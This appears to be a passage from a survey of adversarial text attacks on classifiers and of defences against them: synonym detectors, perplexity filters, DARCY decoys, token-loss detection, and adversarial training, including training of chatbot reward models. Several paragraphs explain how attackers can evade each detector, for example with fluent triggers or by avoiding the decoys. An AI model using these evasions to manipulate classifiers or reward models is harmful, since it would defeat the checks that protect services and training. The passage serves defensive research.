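For example, a WordNet attack might replace "story" in "a small love story" with "taradiddle". The detector would replace "taradiddle" with a more common synonym, and the original label would probably return. The detector also replaces unusual words in ordinary reviews, but the labels of those reviews should hardly depend on such words. Lowering the size of the drop that triggers an alarm catches more attacks but also flags more innocent texts.

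The method has nothing to replace when the substitutes are common words. If δ is low, the first step would not mark "pleasure" as a substitute for "delight" or "ham" for "pie". An attacker who knows about the detector can forbid rare substitutes. This reduces the number of candidates, which matters more for WordNet, which offers about three substitutes per word, than for HowNet, which offers eleven or more.

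### Finding trigger phrases

The first universal triggers can also be detected because they contain rare words. Song and colleagues report that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur 14 times on average in the SST training data, compared with about 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. But a filter that checks only for rare words would also flag genuine reviews that name the actor Ralph Fiennes.

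#### Perplexity

A language model can score the whole phrase instead of its separate words. A string of unrelated words has a high perplexity, so a filter could reject any text above some limit. In a long text, however, the other words dilute the trigger's effect. Suppose ordinary words have an average loss of 4 under the language model and the three trigger words average 9. An ordinary text then has a perplexity of about 55. Putting the trigger in front raises it to about 105 for a 20-word review, but only to about 59 for a 200-word one. A filter for long texts therefore has to score short passages separately.

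Natural triggers are meant to defeat this filter. On SNLI, the eight-word triggers by Song and colleagues had a lower loss under GPT-2 than the dataset's own sentences, so a limit strict enough to catch them would also reject much of the ordinary text. On film reviews, the triggers were more unusual than the reviews but much less unusual than unrestricted triggers.

Grammar checkers help even less. One online checker found errors in 12.5% of the words in natural triggers for film reviews and 15.6% in unrestricted ones. For the SNLI triggers, the figures were 2.1% and 4.2%, which is too low for the checker to work as a filter, even against lists of unrelated words.

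#### Decoys

Another approach is to plant decoys, known in computer security as honeypots, that attract attackers so that the defender can observe them. In DARCY, a defence by Le, Park and Lee (2021), the defender trains the model so that certain hidden phrases push it strongly towards a label. These phrases are in effect backdoor triggers that the owner has planted. An attacker who follows the gradient in search of a universal trigger is likely to find one of them, because nothing else changes the output as much. The defender knows what the model's internal values look like when a decoy is active and flags any text that produces them.

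The trap works only if the attacker searches for triggers on the protected model. Searching on a different model, or counting words in a public dataset as with "nobody" in SNLI, may not lead the attacker to a decoy. An attacker who suspects a trap can also discard the most effective triggers and use weaker ones.

#### Token loss

*Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* (2024) describes a detector that looks for words with too much influence. It removes each token of a text in turn and records the model's loss on the rest. In ordinary texts, these losses vary little because no single word decides the label. If the text contains a universal trigger, removing one of the trigger's words changes the loss a great deal. The detector flags the text if the variation exceeds a threshold.

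The researchers tested it on SST-2, MR, AG News and Yelp, with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts. At its best, it caught 99.6% of the triggers and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the ordinary texts. It also caught 87% to 94% of the texts altered by PWWS and by three versions of TextBugger, which suggests those attacks leave similar traces.

Attacks are rare in practice, so even a 6.8% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of 10,000 reviews contain a trigger, the detector finds nearly all of them but also flags about 673 ordinary reviews, so only 13% of its alarms are real. That could be acceptable if a person checks the flagged texts, but not if the service deletes them automatically.

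Short texts cause the most trouble. In "the film is a quiet delight", the word "delight" largely determines the verdict, so the values vary strongly even without an attack. The researchers added a special threshold for short texts, which reduced false alarms by about 50% according to the paper's Chinese abstract, but to 50% according to the English one.

Other detectors look at how influence is spread over the words. Alajmi and colleagues mention one from 2023 that measures the entropy of the words' importance scores, which is low when a few words dominate. All of these methods need an extra model run for each token, or something similar, so long texts take a lot of computation. They are all also vulnerable to an attacker who can query the detector and look for a phrase that spreads its influence more evenly.

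### Whether adversarial training carries over

Adversarial training teaches the model to give the right answer despite an attack, so the attack does not need to be recognised. Its value depends on whether the protection extends to attacks not used in training.

In experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, training BERT on single Charmer edits protected it against such edits but not against TextFooler. Training on TextGrad, a word-replacement attack that uses gradients, helped against TextFooler but not against single Charmer edits. The researchers also conclude that word-level training makes a model more vulnerable to character edits. Charmer's success rate did rise by 3.32 points after that training, but the rate is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 4.87 points, so the rise could be chance.

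Pruthi and colleagues found that the same kind of training hardly helped, even against the typos it used. They attribute this to attacks on words that had not been attacked during training. The Charmer experiments used more intensive training, which generated new attacks throughout and also penalised differences between the model's outputs for the original and altered text.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, from February 2026, reports a more favourable result for some combinations. It covers models that score texts instead of labelling them, such as search models and the reward models that rate a chatbot's answers during training. An attack on a reward model succeeds if it lifts a rejected answer above the preferred one. The next table gives the success rates for reward models, with the average number of steps in brackets. Simple edits are random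 changes to letters and words. The attacker could take up to 512 steps, keeping 16 versions at a time, and a failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Trained on | Simple edits | HotFlip word swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
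| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| A combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Inserting an unrelated sentence counts as a success if it raises the score of a good answer. The combination also includes small changes to the word vectors during training.

Training on either simple edits or HotFlip swaps made the other attack harder, so some protection carried over. But the simple edits include deleted, doubled and swapped words, so they are closer to word attacks than Charmer's single-character edits are. Against words suggested by a language model, every kind of training left the success rate at 96% or more, though the attacker needed more steps. The Charmer experiments measured only the success rate, and by that measure this result would have looked like no protection.

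Defending against inserted text, the change most similar to a universal trigger, required training on inserted text. In rerankers, which sort search results, inserting an unrelated sentence raised a passage's score in 21.1% of cases. This rate was 23.0% after training on simple edits and 0.20% after training on inserted sentences.

The two studies also differ on how training affected ordinary performance. In the Charmer experiments, both kinds of training made BERT less accurate on ordinary sentences. The rerankers trained on the combination became slightly better at their normal task, with an average score of 62.4 instead of 61.5. The later study suggests that a defender can combine several kinds of attack in training without losing ordinary performance, but it did not test classifiers, and none of its models withstood every attack.

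### Three answers for each kind of change

The percentages for substitutes come from the study with 378 participants. Participants gave unaltered texts the expected label in 89% of cases and found them suspicious in 21%.

| Change | Keeps its true label? | Odd to a reader? | Can a program flag or undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | Nearly always in reader tests | Visible, but a few look like ordinary slips | Often, unless the attacker searches against the corrector |
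| Look-alike and invisible characters | Yes, if the text looks the same | No, except for accents and similar marks | Easily, with a check of the character codes |
| WordNet and HowNet substitutes | 75% (PWWS) and 64% (HowNet swarm) | 66% and 69% suspected | Mainly when the substitutes are rare words |
| Universal triggers | Doubtful for some tasks and seldom tested | Usually; natural triggers in about half of judgements | Up to 99.6% found, with 6.8% false alarms; fluent phrases can pass perplexity filters |
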